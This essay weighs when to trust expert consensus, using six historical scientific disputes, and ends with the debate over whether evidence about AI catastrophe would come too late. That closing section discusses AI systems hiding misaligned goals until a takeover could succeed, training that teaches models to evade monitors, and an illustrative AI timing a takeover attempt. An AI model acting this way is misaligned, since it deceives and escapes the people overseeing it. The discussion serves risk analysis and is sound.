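The woman with hay fever put the downside of trying the spray at 2, which covered only the first month. Suppose the trial also carries a 1% chance of damaging her liver years later, a harm of 500. The expected harm is 5, so the value of trying falls from +2 to −3. If only permanent use caused the damage, she would run that risk only if she kept using the spray after the trial. The expected harm would then be 0.23 × 5 = 1.15, and trying the spray would still be worth about +0.85. Her decision therefore depends on the risk of later liver damage, which she hasn't measured and may not have thought of.

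She can't learn the risk from her own trial either. With the original figures, a risk of 0.4% is enough to make the trial a bad bet. Researchers would need to follow about 750 users and see no cases to be 95% confident that the risk was lower than that. If her liver were still fine after thirty years, she would have learned almost nothing about the risk, since even at a risk of 1%, 99 in 100 people would be fine.

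Experts may also know the downsides of a test better than the dissenter does. A doctor who advises against a remedy may know about a rare side effect as well as the lack of evidence that it works. For example, bright light can set off mania in some people with bipolar disorder, which someone who considers only the price of the bulbs will miss. A person who defers to experts on whether a treatment works but guesses at its risks is still relying on their own judgment for half the question. Guessing is worse when the harm is irreversible, because the test result can't be used to undo it.

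The harm can also fall on someone else. If the 1% risk in the example fell on the woman's neighbour, the trial would still be worth +2 to her, but the two of them together would lose 3. Someone who takes leftover antibiotics for a cold risks very little, but helps to breed resistant bacteria that will infect other people. Thalidomide, which a German company began selling as a sedative in 1957, did harm that was both delayed and suffered by others. A pregnant woman could tell within a night or two that it helped her sleep, and doctors thought it unusually safe. By the time companies withdrew it in 1961 and 1962, it had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children.

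Refusing to test can also harm others. The obstetricians who dismissed Semmelweis avoided some trouble and an insult, but their patients suffered for it. Douglas's two kinds of error, accepting a false claim and rejecting a true one, matter here as much as in a laboratory. A dissenter who says a trial has little downside and an expert who says it isn't worth the bother should both have to say whose risks and benefits they are counting.

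Cheap tests are also easy to repeat, which helps only if people count every test. Someone who tries ten useless sprays has an 89% chance that at least one will seem to help. That doesn't make each trial a mistake, and someone who recorded all ten would still give each apparent success a credence of 17%. People go wrong when they forget the other nine and treat one apparent success as a discovery. If each spray also had a 1% chance of causing a delayed harm, twenty trials would carry an 18% chance of at least one such harm.

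Repeating the test on one spray until it works is worse. Suppose the woman tests it in up to five separate months and tells her friends only about a month when it helped. A useless spray has a 67% chance of producing such a month and a good one almost 100%, so the likelihood ratio is about 1.5 and her friends' credence should rise from 5% to about 7%. But if she knows that four months failed before the fifth succeeded, and nothing else changed, the four failures far outweigh the one success, and her own credence should fall below 0.1%.

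## Dissent from expert opinion when the answer took decades

Someone who doubts a hay fever spray can test it within a month, but some scientific disputes have outlasted the people who began them. Dissenters cannot prove that they are right while such a dispute continues, so under the testability rule they would defer. The dissenters turned out to be right in four of the six disputes below, but the cases were picked to include both outcomes, so that proportion does not show how often dissenters are right in general.

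### Kelvin, Perry and the age of the Earth

William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, was the most eminent British physicist of his day, and he calculated the age of the Earth from its heat. Rock gets warmer with depth, by about 36°C per kilometre on the figures he used. He supposed that the Earth began as a ball of rock at 3,900°C and had been cooling from the surface ever since. The longer such a ball cools, the more gently its temperature rises with depth, so the gradient gives the age:

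age = (starting temperature ÷ temperature gradient)² ÷ (π × thermal diffusivity)

Kelvin's formula for the Earth's age depends on thermal diffusivity, a measure of how quickly heat spreads through a material. With the value for ordinary rock, it gives about 100 million years. Kelvin allowed a range of 24 to 400 million years and later favoured about 20 million. Geologists now put the age at about 4.5 billion years. By Kelvin's formula, a planet that old would get only about 5°C hotter per kilometre of depth. Temperatures in deep mines rose faster than that, which seemed to rule out such an age.

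John Perry, an engineer who had once been Kelvin's assistant, accepted Kelvin's arithmetic but disputed his assumption that the Earth is solid all the way through. Perry proposed in 1895 that only a thin outer layer is rigid and that the hot rock beneath it circulates very slowly. This circulation keeps carrying heat to the base of the rigid layer, so the temperature gradient stays steep for far longer. If that layer is 50 kilometres thick, a gradient of 36°C per kilometre puts the rock beneath it at about 1,800°C. The Earth would have taken roughly two billion years to cool to that temperature. A modern version of the calculation in American Scientist (2007) allows an age of two or three billion years.

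Scientific American's *Lord Kelvin on the Age of the Earth* records that Kelvin replied by citing new measurements, which gave no support to the idea that rock conducts heat better when it is hot. Perry had relied on that idea in one version of his argument. But this quick laboratory test did not address the main objection, that rock circulates.

Geologists opposed Kelvin almost unanimously, as England, Molnar and Richter report in *John Perry's neglected critique of Kelvin's age for the Earth*, so his view was not a consensus of all the relevant experts. Lewis admits that choosing between groups of experts can be hard. In the early 1940s, for example, explosives specialists would probably have denied that anybody could build a bomb thousands of times more powerful than existing ones, and the physicists working on the atomic bomb would have disagreed. He suggests checking which group has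 persuaded the other. In the 1890s that test would have favoured Kelvin, because geologists had once assumed that the Earth had no datable beginning, and their long argument with him had persuaded them to accept a finite age.

Nobody could date a rock directly until physicists discovered radioactivity and learned to measure how much of a radioactive element had decayed. By 1956 the American geochemist Clair Patterson had used this method to show that the Earth is about 4.5 billion years old.

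According to American Scientist, adding radioactive heat to Kelvin's calculation of the Earth's age hardly changes the answer, because in 100 million years only the heat from the outermost 100 kilometres or so could have reached the surface. Most geologists still believe that he went wrong because he didn't know about this heat. Perry had found the real mistake almost a decade before anyone proposed that explanation, but he revered Kelvin and didn't press the point. Many of the biologists who welcomed Perry's conclusion admitted that they couldn't follow his argument.

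### Wegener and the moving continents

England and his colleagues argue that geologists might have accepted continental drift decades earlier if they had accepted Perry's idea that rock circulates inside the Earth. In 1912 Alfred Wegener, a German meteorologist, proposed that the continents had once formed a single landmass and had since moved apart. Most geologists thought that continents did not move.

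Wegener's evidence came from several fields. The coasts on either side of the Atlantic fit together, and rocks and fossils match across the ocean. NASA Earth Observatory's *Alfred Wegener (1880-1930)* describes traces of ancient ice scattered over almost half the globe, including its hottest deserts. On Wegener's map of the joined continents, they cluster around the South Pole. Geologists had explained the matching fossils by supposing that land between the continents had sunk, but by Wegener's time they knew that continents float on denser rock, so a whole continent could not have sunk.

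Wegener was much less convincing about what moved the continents. He suggested the Earth's rotation and the pull of the tides, which were far too weak, and he conceded in 1929 that the Newton of drift theory had not yet appeared. He also claimed to have measured the movement, and this was the part of his theory that others could check soonest. Surveys of Greenland's longitude seemed to show it moving west by tens of metres a year, about a thousand times faster than continents really move.

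In *Continental Drift*, the historian Oreskes argues that geologists did not reject the theory for lack of a mechanism. Scientists debated several mechanisms, including the British geologist Arthur Holmes's proposal that heat from radioactivity makes the rock below the crust circulate, carrying the continents along. The rise of Scandinavia since its ice sheet melted had already shown that apparently solid rock can flow over long periods.

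Oreskes thinks that American geologists resisted drift partly because of their methods. They admired scientists who weighed several hypotheses at once, and thought Wegener had begun with a theory and gone looking for support. They also had a successful theory to protect. American surveyors had predicted small variations in gravity across the United States very precisely by assuming that mountains stand high because the rock beneath them is lighter. Drift implied that collisions would thicken the crust instead. Accurate, repeated feedback on gravity therefore made the experts more confident about drift, even though it didn't settle that question. In 1933 two American geologists explained the fossils by land bridges that had risen from the sea and later sunk, but their only evidence for the bridges was the fossils.

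Discover's *Continental Drift* judges that many of the criticisms made at a 1926 conference in New York were valid. *American Intransigence* (2007) argues that the case made there was not strong enough to rule out every theory of moving continents. These judgments are compatible, because the critics could refute Wegener's account of the forces that moved continents without explaining away the evidence of past ice.

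Geologists lacked a record of the sea floor. In the 1950s British researchers found, from the magnetism of old rocks, that India and Australia had probably moved. The American geologist Harry Hess then suggested that new sea floor forms at mid-ocean ridges and spreads outward. The Earth's magnetic field has reversed many times, so if Hess was right, the floor on each side of a ridge should carry matching stripes of rock magnetised in opposite directions. The US Navy had paid for much of the ocean surveying after the war, and by 1966 researchers had found the stripes in the survey data.

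Pellegrini (2019), in *Styles of Thought on the Continental Drift Debate*, argues that evidence alone didn't decide the matter. He describes a centuries-long contest between people inclined to see the Earth as fixed and people inclined to see it as changing. Those inclinations may explain why each side found its own evidence so persuasive, but not why so many geologists changed sides within a few years of 1966. Fano and Macchia, in *Robustness and The Rejection of Wegener's Continental Drift in the Thirties*, add that the theory those geologists accepted, plate tectonics, differs a good deal from Wegener's. He was right that continents move but wrong about how and how fast.

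### Lead in petrol

Patterson dated the Earth by measuring lead, and he found so much stray lead in his samples and chemicals that he had to build an ultra-clean laboratory. He concluded that industry had contaminated the whole planet with lead, partly by adding it to petrol.

Other scientists had raised the alarm forty years earlier. In 1921 researchers at General Motors discovered that tetraethyl lead stopped engines from knocking. Soon after production began, more than 300 workers became psychotic and at least 13 died, according to Needleman (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe*. The US Surgeon General called a conference in May 1925. Everybody there agreed that factories had to protect their workers, but they disagreed about whether exhaust fumes would harm everyone else.

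Alice Hamilton, a Harvard expert on industrial poisons, and Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, warned that fumes from leaded petrol would poison people. *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* quotes Henderson's forecast that the poisoning would develop so insidiously that leaded petrol would be almost universal before the public noticed. Robert Kehoe, a physician working for the manufacturers, replied that they would stop selling it as soon as anyone showed an actual hazard. Until then, he said, the critics were offering only opinions.

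The critics had little evidence about exhaust fumes. In 1926 a committee of seven experts reported that it saw no good grounds for a ban, but warned that longer use might cause chronic disease and that the research must continue. *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"* (Nriagu, 1998) reports that the Public Health Service left the research to the industry, which built Kehoe a laboratory, paid his salary and financed most of his work.

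Kehoe found lead in the bodies of factory workers who didn't handle the additive, and concluded that lead was a normal part of the human body. When critics said these workers had also been breathing lead, he looked for an unexposed group and tested people in a Mexican village. The villagers had lead in their bodies too, but they ate from pottery that contained lead, and hardly any group in the world was unexposed.

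Patterson found better comparisons in ancient mummies, deep-sea tuna and old Greenland ice. In a 1965 article, he estimated that Americans carried about 100 times the natural amount of lead. He insisted that "typical" didn't mean "natural", and that neither meant "harmless". The journal asked Kehoe to review the article, and he recommended publishing it so that everybody could see how ignorant Patterson was. At a Senate hearing the next year, Kehoe acknowledged that few people would be as certain as he was, and said he had more experience than anyone alive.

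Patterson soon lost his research contracts with the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute. The National Academy of Sciences left him off a panel on lead that included several industry scientists. In 1972 the panel reported that it saw no good evidence of harm at low levels. According to *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead*, the Environmental Protection Agency distrusted the panel's independence and did not base its own assessment on the report. The agency announced its first health-based limit on lead in petrol in December 1973.

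Patterson had shown that people carried far too much lead, but not what it did to them. *Human Health Risks from Low-Level Environmental Exposures* gives 1979 as the date of the first convincing evidence that low levels of lead reduce children's intelligence, which came from Needleman's measurements of lead in children's milk teeth. Needleman went on to write the history of the dispute cited above, so he was not a neutral historian, but the later figures support him. The average level in American children's blood fell from 15 micrograms per decilitre in 1978 to 3.6 by the 1990s, as refiners removed lead from petrol.

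### Breast cancer surgery

In the 1890s William Halsted, a surgeon in Baltimore, began treating breast cancer by removing the breast, the chest muscles beneath it and the lymph nodes in the armpit. He thought the disease spread outward in an orderly way, so a surgeon who cut widely enough could remove all of it. The cancer returned in the chest in only 3 of his first 50 patients, a far better result than European surgeons reported. His radical mastectomy was the standard American operation for more than 70 years, although it often left women with a hollowed chest and a swollen arm.

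Halsted could learn fairly quickly whether the cancer came back in the same place, but it took much more time to learn whether his patients lived longer. George Crile Jr., a surgeon at the Cleveland Clinic, argued from the 1950s onwards that they didn't. He thought that by the time most women saw a surgeon, the cancer was either still local, so a smaller operation would do, or had spread too far for any operation to cure. In 1955 he took his case to the public, which angered many surgeons.

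Crile had evidence from patients who had smaller operations, but it couldn't settle the question because surgeons tend to choose bigger operations for some women and smaller ones for others, so the groups may differ from the start. A few European surgeons had also reported good results from less surgery combined with radiation. Many American surgeons thought it unethical to decide at random how much tissue to remove.

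Between 1971 and 1974, a group led by Bernard Fisher, a surgeon in Pittsburgh, randomly assigned 1,665 women to radical mastectomy or to less extensive treatment. In the 25-year results, reported in 2002, among women with no sign of cancer in their lymph nodes, those who had only the breast removed died at 1.03 times the rate of those who had the radical operation. The margin of error ran from 0.87 to 1.23, so the trial could not exclude a modest difference in either direction.

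In a second trial, which began in 1976, some women had only the tumour removed, with or without radiation, and others had the whole breast removed. After 20 years about 46% of each tumour-only group were alive, as were about 47% of the women who had the whole breast removed. The cancer had returned in the same breast in 39% of those who had only the tumour removed without radiation and 14% of those who also had radiation, so Halsted's early measure was a poor guide to survival. It had some value, though, since researchers who pooled many trials estimated in 2005 that preventing four such recurrences avoids about one death from breast cancer within 15 years. Bernard Fisher and Crile were right about the operation but went too far in suggesting that local treatment hardly affects survival.

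### Ronald Fisher on smoking

In 1957, Ronald Fisher (no relation to Bernard), who did more than anyone else to establish the randomised experiment, began to dispute the evidence that smoking causes lung cancer. The consensus that it does was already fairly firm. According to *Tobacco and the invention of quitting*, a study group formed by the US Public Health Service in 1956 concluded that heavy smoking causes the disease, and the Surgeon General told a hearing in 1957 that the evidence was growing and consistent.

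The epidemiologists Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill asked about 40,000 British doctors how much they smoked and then recorded their deaths. By 1956 heavy smokers were dying of lung cancer at a rate of 1.66 per thousand a year, compared with 0.07 for non-smokers. They had no randomised experiment because they couldn't order people to smoke for thirty years.

Ronald Fisher suggested that some people might carry a gene that both inclines them to smoke and gives them cancer. He had data on twins to support a genetic influence on smoking. About a quarter of identical pairs differed clearly in their smoking habits, compared with half of the non-identical pairs. He also noticed that lung cancer patients in an earlier survey by Doll and Hill were slightly less likely than other patients to say they inhaled.

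His gene was a reasonable hypothesis, and in 1959 the statistician Jerome Cornfield and his colleagues worked out what it would have to be like. Suppose that smoking is harmless and that smokers have nine times the lung cancer rate of non-smokers. Let the gene multiply a carrier's risk by r, and let s and n be the shares of smokers and non-smokers who carry it. Then:

[1 + s(r − 1)] ÷ [1 + n(r − 1)] = 9

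Rearranging gives s = 9n + 8 ÷ (r − 1). The gene would therefore have to be more than nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers and, because s cannot exceed 1, multiply the risk at least ninefold. Nobody had found a gene anything like this. Nor could genes explain why lung cancer, rare in 1900, had become common in men within fifty years, which is far too little time for a population's genes to change so much.

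In 2008 geneticists found variants that affect both how heavily people smoke and how likely they are to get lung cancer. Each copy of a variant raises the odds of cancer by about 30%, mostly because carriers smoke more. So Fisher was right that such genes exist, but they couldn't explain the link between smoking and lung cancer without smoking being a cause, as his argument required.

Fisher died in 1962. Official reports in Britain that year and in the United States in 1964 concluded that smoking causes lung cancer. Some critics have pointed out that he smoked a pipe and advised the tobacco industry. That may help explain why he continued to disagree, but it doesn't affect the strength of Cornfield's calculation.

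### Duesberg on HIV

Peter Duesberg had better credentials for his dispute than anyone else in these six cases. He was a molecular biologist at Berkeley who had done distinguished work on retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. From 1987 he argued that HIV was harmless and that recreational drugs and malnutrition caused AIDS. He later also blamed AZT, the first drug for treating HIV. His best point was that tests found the virus in very few of the immune cells that AIDS patients were losing, so it wasn't clear how it could destroy so many. He also thought it odd that a virus would take about ten years to make people ill.

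Those were good questions in 1987, and virologists didn't fully understand the answers. But the lack of a known mechanism was weaker evidence than it seemed. People who had received contaminated blood were also developing AIDS, including babies and elderly people who had never taken recreational drugs. Haemophiliacs provided an even better comparison, because they need regular injections of a clotting agent made from other people's blood, and only some batches contained HIV.

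In 1995 Sarah Darby and her colleagues reported that, before the HIV epidemic, British people with severe haemophilia had died at a rate of about 8 per thousand a year. The rate stayed at 8 among patients without HIV but rose to 81 by 1991–92 among those with it. Both groups used clotting agents, so the treatment could not explain the difference.

In the same year, two teams showed that people with HIV make and destroy enormous amounts of the virus every day, which answered much of the question about mechanism. Drug combinations that block HIV came into wide use in 1996, and the American death rate from AIDS fell by almost half the next year, but Duesberg still didn't change his mind.

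### Reasonable at the time, and right in the end

The table shows separately whether each dissenter was reasonable and whether they were right, since a person can be either one without the other. "Reasonable" here means that the dissenter's confidence suited the evidence available at the time.

| Dissenter | Prevailing view | Why it took so long | What settled it | Reasonable then? | Right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
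| Perry, 1895 | Kelvin's physics limited the Earth's age to tens or hundreds of millions of years | Nobody could date rocks | Dating by radioactive decay | Yes | Yes, about Kelvin's error |
| Wegener, 1912 | Continents don't move sideways | Nobody had surveyed the sea floor | Magnetic stripes, by 1966 | Yes about the movement, no about its cause and speed | Mostly |
| Hamilton and Henderson, 1925; Patterson, 1965 | Lead from exhaust fumes is harmless | Slow effects, poor measurements, research controlled by industry | Studies of children and falling blood lead, 1970s onwards | Yes | Yes |
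| Crile, 1950s | Breast cancer needs radical surgery | Cancer returns after years; surgeons resisted randomising | Bernard Fisher's trials, 1970s to 2002 | Yes to doubt it, less so to be sure | Mostly |
| Ronald Fisher, 1957 | Smoking causes lung cancer | Cancer takes decades; nobody could run an experiment | Studies of smokers' deaths, by 1964 | Briefly | No |
| Duesberg, 1987 | HIV causes AIDS | Illness follows infection by about ten years | Haemophiliacs and new drugs, 1995–97 | At first, in part | No |

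These verdicts are easier to reach now than they would have been at the time. The first four rows may be too generous, because it is easy to see good reasoning wherever the conclusion was right. Wegener's critics also had reasonable arguments, and so did Kelvin.

Credentials would have been a poor way to predict which dissenters were right. Wegener was a meteorologist writing about geology and Perry was an engineer correcting a physicist, while the two who were wrong were leading experts in statistics and retroviruses. Whether anyone could explain the mechanism would also have been a poor guide. Wegener's critics said that he couldn't explain what moved the continents, and Duesberg said that virologists couldn't explain how HIV killed immune cells. In both cases, there was enough other evidence to be fairly confident that the process was real before anyone knew how it worked.

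All of these disputes produced useful evidence long before the final answer, so a long delay does not mean that nobody can judge. Someone could have worked out in 1959 that Ronald Fisher's gene had to be implausibly powerful, and could have seen in the 1920s that sunken continents didn't make sense. But most people would have needed a lot of technical knowledge to judge these arguments, and their only quick signal was what the experts thought.

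### What it cost to wait

Geologists lost decades of progress by rejecting Wegener, but few other people suffered. The long argument over breast cancer surgery did more harm, because surgeons went on removing women's chest muscles for no benefit that anyone could later find. But Crile could have been wrong, and a sudden switch to small operations would then have led to more deaths. The right way to settle the question was a trial, which could have started decades sooner.

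Waiting for proof in the petrol dispute was a decision to expose the public in the meantime. One doctor at the 1925 conference proposed the opposite rule, which was to keep leaded petrol off the market until someone had shown it to be safe. To compare the two, let p be the probability that the fumes are harmful, h the yearly net harm if they are, and b the yearly benefit if they aren't. If finding out takes equally long under both rules, holding the petrol back is better when:

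p × h > (1 − p) × b

If the harm would be 20 times as large as the benefit, a credence of about 5% in the harm is enough to justify objecting, so Hamilton and Henderson didn't need to be nearly certain. This reverses the argument for trying a cheap spray, because here the doubters wanted to avoid the experiment.

The comparison also assumes that research goes equally fast under either rule, which unfairly favours Kehoe's. Under his rule, the company with the best access to the facts would lose its market if it found a hazard. Under the opposite rule, it would have had to pay for convincing research before it could earn anything. But as Nriagu notes, nobody can prove that something is perfectly safe, so a ban that lasted until safety was proven could have lasted for ever. A fairer rule would have let independent researchers decide how much evidence was enough.

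Nriagu estimated that American cars burned more than six million tons of lead between 1926 and 1985. *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century* reports that 99.8% of young children in a US survey of 1976–80 had more than 5 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood, which is above today's threshold for action. *Childhood Lead‐Exposure Prevention Through Predictive Mapping of At‐Risk Housing Nationwide* cites a calculation by Michael McFarland and his colleagues that Americans alive in 2015 had lost about 824 million IQ points to leaded petrol, or about two and a half points each. The figure depends on estimates of how blood lead affects intelligence, but even a much smaller loss would be a lot of harm to cause to prevent engine knock, especially since refiners later managed without lead.

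A smoker who waited for proof also made a choice, and he could have avoided the worst of the harm by quitting on his own. In 2004 Doll and his colleagues reported that people who stop smoking at 40 live about nine years longer than those who continue, and people who stop at 50 live about six years longer. A man who was 40 in 1954, and put off stopping until the official report of 1964, lost about three years of life on average. Stopping would have been sensible even if he had thought Ronald Fisher was probably right. Fisher can bear only a small part of the blame for smoking deaths, because the tobacco companies were working hard to keep the public in doubt.

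Most of the harm in the HIV dispute came from acting on the dissenters' view. Thabo Mbeki, who became president of South Africa in 1999, took an interest in their arguments and put Duesberg on an advisory panel in 2000. His government then delayed antiretroviral drugs, even for pregnant women, though a cheap short course could protect their babies. Large-scale treatment began only after a court ruling in 2002 and a change of policy in 2003.

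Pride Chigwedere and his colleagues at Harvard estimated in 2008 that, between 2000 and 2005, the delay had caused more than 330,000 deaths and led to 35,000 babies being born with HIV. They compared the number of people who received the drugs with the number they thought the country could have treated, assuming it could have reached half of those in need by 2005. Nicoli Nattrass, an economist in Cape Town, used the record of the Western Cape, a province that had moved faster, to estimate about 343,000 avoidable deaths between 1999 and 2007. Both figures depend on assumptions about how fast the whole country could have moved. Duesberg didn't make the policy, and the government had other objections to the drugs, including their price, but a modest president would have listened to nearly all the world's virologists.

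### Why a list like this can't give a success rate

People who want to defend a dissenter often list earlier dissenters who were right, usually including Wegener and Semmelweis. Such a list depends on whom people remember. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people reject the consensus on slow questions and 20 of them are right. If historians remember ten of those 20 and only five of the 980 who were wrong, two thirds of the dissenters they remember will have been right, although only 2% of all the dissenters were.

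In the example, historians are 98 times as likely to remember a dissenter who was right as one who was wrong, but nobody knows the real figure. Wrong dissenters are usually forgotten unless they were very prominent. Duesberg is remembered partly because a president listened to him, and Ronald Fisher's dissent is remembered partly because he was already famous for other work.

People who were right can also be forgotten. Pellegrini shows that others had suggested moving continents long before Wegener, including the geographer Abraham Ortelius, who wrote in 1596 that earthquakes and floods had torn America away from Europe and Africa. When geologists accepted drift in the 1960s, they looked back for a founder and chose Wegener. Ortelius had noticed that the coasts matched, but he could hardly have had good grounds for the rest of his claim, so counting him as a vindicated dissenter would give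 him credit for luck. The physicist Trefil also objects to the popular legend that Wegener's book was ignored, because scientists debated it widely in Germany.

Lewis maintains that mistaken mavericks outnumber those who are right, and that most people who think they have new evidence against a consensus are wrong, but he gives no count. He may well be right, because a question usually has many wrong answers and only one or a few right ones. The letters that cranks send to physicists also make his claim easy to believe. But the claim covers everyone who disputes a consensus. Among dissenting scientists who have relevant training and publish their reasons, the share who are mistaken may be much smaller.

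Lewis also suspects that many people with a good record of dissent are lucky, a point he credits to the philosopher William MacAskill. If 1,000 people each make three bold guesses, each with a 20% chance of success, about eight will get all three right by luck alone. The Australian geologist Samuel Warren Carey defended continental drift in the 1950s, when it was still unpopular. He then spent decades wrongly arguing that the continents had separated because the Earth was growing.

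Nobody seems to have counted how often dissenters in general turn out to be right. Doing so would require a list of dissenters drawn up before anyone knew the answers, and a decision about when each question counted as settled. Juan Miguel Campanario collected cases in which journals or colleagues had rejected work that later won a Nobel Prize. These cases show that experts sometimes reject excellent ideas, but not how often, because he started from the winners.

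*A Decade of Reversal* (2013), by Vinay Prasad and colleagues, examined ten years of articles in a leading medical journal and found 363 that had tested an established practice. In 146 of them (40%), the practice turned out to be no better than what it had replaced, or than doing less. In another 38% it held up. This is a surprisingly high failure rate for expert opinion, but researchers are more likely to test practices they already doubt. It also doesn't follow that 40% of people who reject a practice are right, because many of them choose something worse.

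Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner checked 88 health and environmental alarms that critics of regulation had listed as false. They found only four clear false alarms that had led to unnecessary regulation. In most of the other cases, the danger was real or scientists were still arguing about it. An alarm usually has to persuade many people before a government acts on it, so this result is weak evidence about lone dissenters. It does show that lists of people who were supposedly wrong can be as unreliable as lists of those supposedly proved right.

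## AI catastrophe: why decisive evidence may come too late

The disputes over lead, smoking and breast surgery took decades to settle, but people could still act on the evidence. Refiners took the lead out of petrol, many smokers quit, and surgeons stopped cutting out chest muscles. Some people who work on artificial intelligence fear a catastrophe that would settle the dispute over its dangers too late for anyone to act on the evidence.

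An AI catastrophe is an outcome, such as human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over AI systems, after which no one can learn that their judgment was wrong and then fix the mistake. Extinction would leave nobody to learn. After a permanent loss of control, people might understand their mistake but be unable to fix it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses "loss of control" slightly more broadly, to include cases in which regaining control would be possible but extremely costly. People could learn from those cases, though only after terrible harm.

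In *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted risks by how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover. An existential risk could wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth, or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. People learned to handle fires, epidemics and industrial accidents by trial and error, because such disasters had happened many times and left survivors. Bostrom argued that this approach can't work for existential risks, so people have to foresee them and pay for prevention before anything has gone wrong. In one of his examples, someone asks a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, to solve a mathematical problem. It turns the whole solar system into a calculating machine, killing the person who asked.

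He counts the first atomic explosion, in 1945, as the first existential risk that people created, because some physicists had worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. The bomb's designers had correctly calculated beforehand that it couldn't, but such calculations can be wrong. In 1954 American scientists tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll that exploded with about two and a half times the force they had predicted, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in it would play no part. They could correct that mistake for the next bomb, but nobody could have corrected a mistake about igniting the atmosphere.

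The argument that decisive evidence about AI would come too late runs as follows:

1. An AI catastrophe would be irreversible.
2. None has happened yet, so nobody can learn from an earlier case.
3. People will eventually build AI systems that are able to cause one.
4. Safety methods that work on weaker systems may fail on those systems.
5. So the only decisive test of the methods is to use them on a system that could cause a catastrophe, and if they fail, nobody can use the result.

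This argument is about evidence, not about how likely a catastrophe is. The woman with hay fever had reason to try the spray because she could throw it away after a bad month. After an AI catastrophe, there would be no later decision in which to use what we had learned.

### The first critical attempt

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make the best-known case for the fourth premise in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In a passage quoted in Adler's *Review: If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they describe a gap between "before", when an AI is too weak to kill everyone or to stop engineers from changing its goals, and "after", when it could do both and so must never try. Engineers can test their ideas only before the gap, but those ideas have to work after it on the first try.

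The book's online supplement expands on this. A reader reproduces the passage under *A Non-Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Barak, 2025), a critical response by Boaz Barak, who works on AI safety at OpenAI. Suppose you are thinking of making your colleague Bob the dictator of your country, and you first let him play dictator of your town. Bob behaves well, but the townspeople are watching and can still beat him up. An honest Bob would almost certainly behave well in this test, and a cunning Bob who meant to abuse real power would do so nearly as often. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, and you learn very little from the test.

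Engineers could try to make an AI behave as if it had a real chance to seize power, or examine its internal workings for signs of what it would do. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that both methods rely on a theory of how an AI's thinking changes as it becomes far more capable, which nobody can check until the change has happened. They admit that engineers sometimes succeed on the first try, as designers of space probes have. But those designers had robust tools and strong predictive theories, which Yudkowsky and Soares think AI researchers lack.

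Barak objects that Yudkowsky and Soares's book dwells on accidents in reactors and spacecraft and leaves out the reactors that worked and the spacecraft that returned safely. New conditions alone don't make failure likely. As another reader points out, a machine built in America usually works in Australia. Yudkowsky and Soares have a more specific reason to expect trouble. An AI with goals of its own gains nothing from rebelling while it would lose, but may gain a great deal once it would win. This applies only if the AI's goals conflict with ours and it has enough foresight to wait. A review in Lawfare calls their thesis unproven and lists three questions they don't settle: how hard it is to align an AI, whether a misaligned one would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system.

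The phrase "first try" also understates the difficulty in one respect, because companies will keep building new systems. One reader of Barak's post compares this to a repeated game that you can lose only once. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each new generation of very powerful AI has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of getting through 20 generations safely is then about 67%. Ten safe generations would provide little reassurance, because they have an 82% chance of happening even at that level of risk. They would favor zero risk over a 2% risk by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.2.

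### Many chances to learn

Barak accepts that AI systems may one day be able to cause a catastrophe, and that the damage could reach the level of extinction if they ran much of the world's infrastructure and all suddenly acted maliciously. He rejects the fourth premise because he thinks AI will improve gradually and people will learn from a long series of systems, each only somewhat more capable than the last. His version of the story has many Bobs. One does an intern's work, the next a junior employee's, and later ones manage teams and perhaps run a town. He finds it very unlikely that every one of them would seem perfectly helpful until the day a Bob ruled the world.

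Clara Collier argues similarly in *More Was Possible*, her review of the book for Asterisk. She thinks that if progress is continuous, even if fairly fast, people will have more than one chance to reach the goal. The rebuttal *Contra Collier on IABIED* treats this as one of her two main criticisms.

Barak's best reason is that lying in wait is hard. An AI would have to hide its aims flawlessly, although today's systems do nothing flawlessly. It would also have to pass up smaller gains, such as control of a company, so that a later AI could take over the world. Many copies of it would exist alongside rival systems from other companies, so some would probably act too soon and get caught.

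His critics reply that when companies detect misbehaviour, they will train their systems not to show it. The measured rate of misbehaviour will then fall towards zero and look like progress, even if the training has only taught the systems to hide it. Some experiments support this worry. According to Bengio and colleagues, penalising attempts to evade oversight can produce systems whose outputs evade the monitoring instead of doing what the developers intended.

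One reader gives an example of how gradual progress could still end in a sudden break. Suppose an AI's chance of a successful takeover rises by one percentage point a day, and it will try only when it estimates that chance at 23% or more. It behaves perfectly for 22 days and attempts a takeover on the 23rd. A cautious company could trick it into overestimating its chance by five points, so that it tries on day 18, when its real chance is 18%. If it fails, the company has learned something valuable, but the experiment is very dangerous, and it isn't clear what the company should do next.

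Barak expects present alignment methods to fail at larger scale, and he says humanity could see failure after failure and still waste every chance to respond. If that happened, the evidence would have come in time, but people would have responded to it badly. His view also includes a prediction that people can check in advance, that serious harms from AI will grow in size well before one could kill everyone.

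That prediction is less comforting if progress suddenly speeds up. Barak thinks the only plausible route to a sudden jump is AI that trains its own successor with ever less effort. If training took eight months, then four, then two, and kept halving, every successor would be trained within 16 months, leaving very little time to study each one. He sees no sign of this so far, because better AI has mostly required more computing hardware, which takes time to build.

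### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject the third premise, at least for the foreseeable future. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet. They see it as a tool that people can keep control of without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs, and they consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent.

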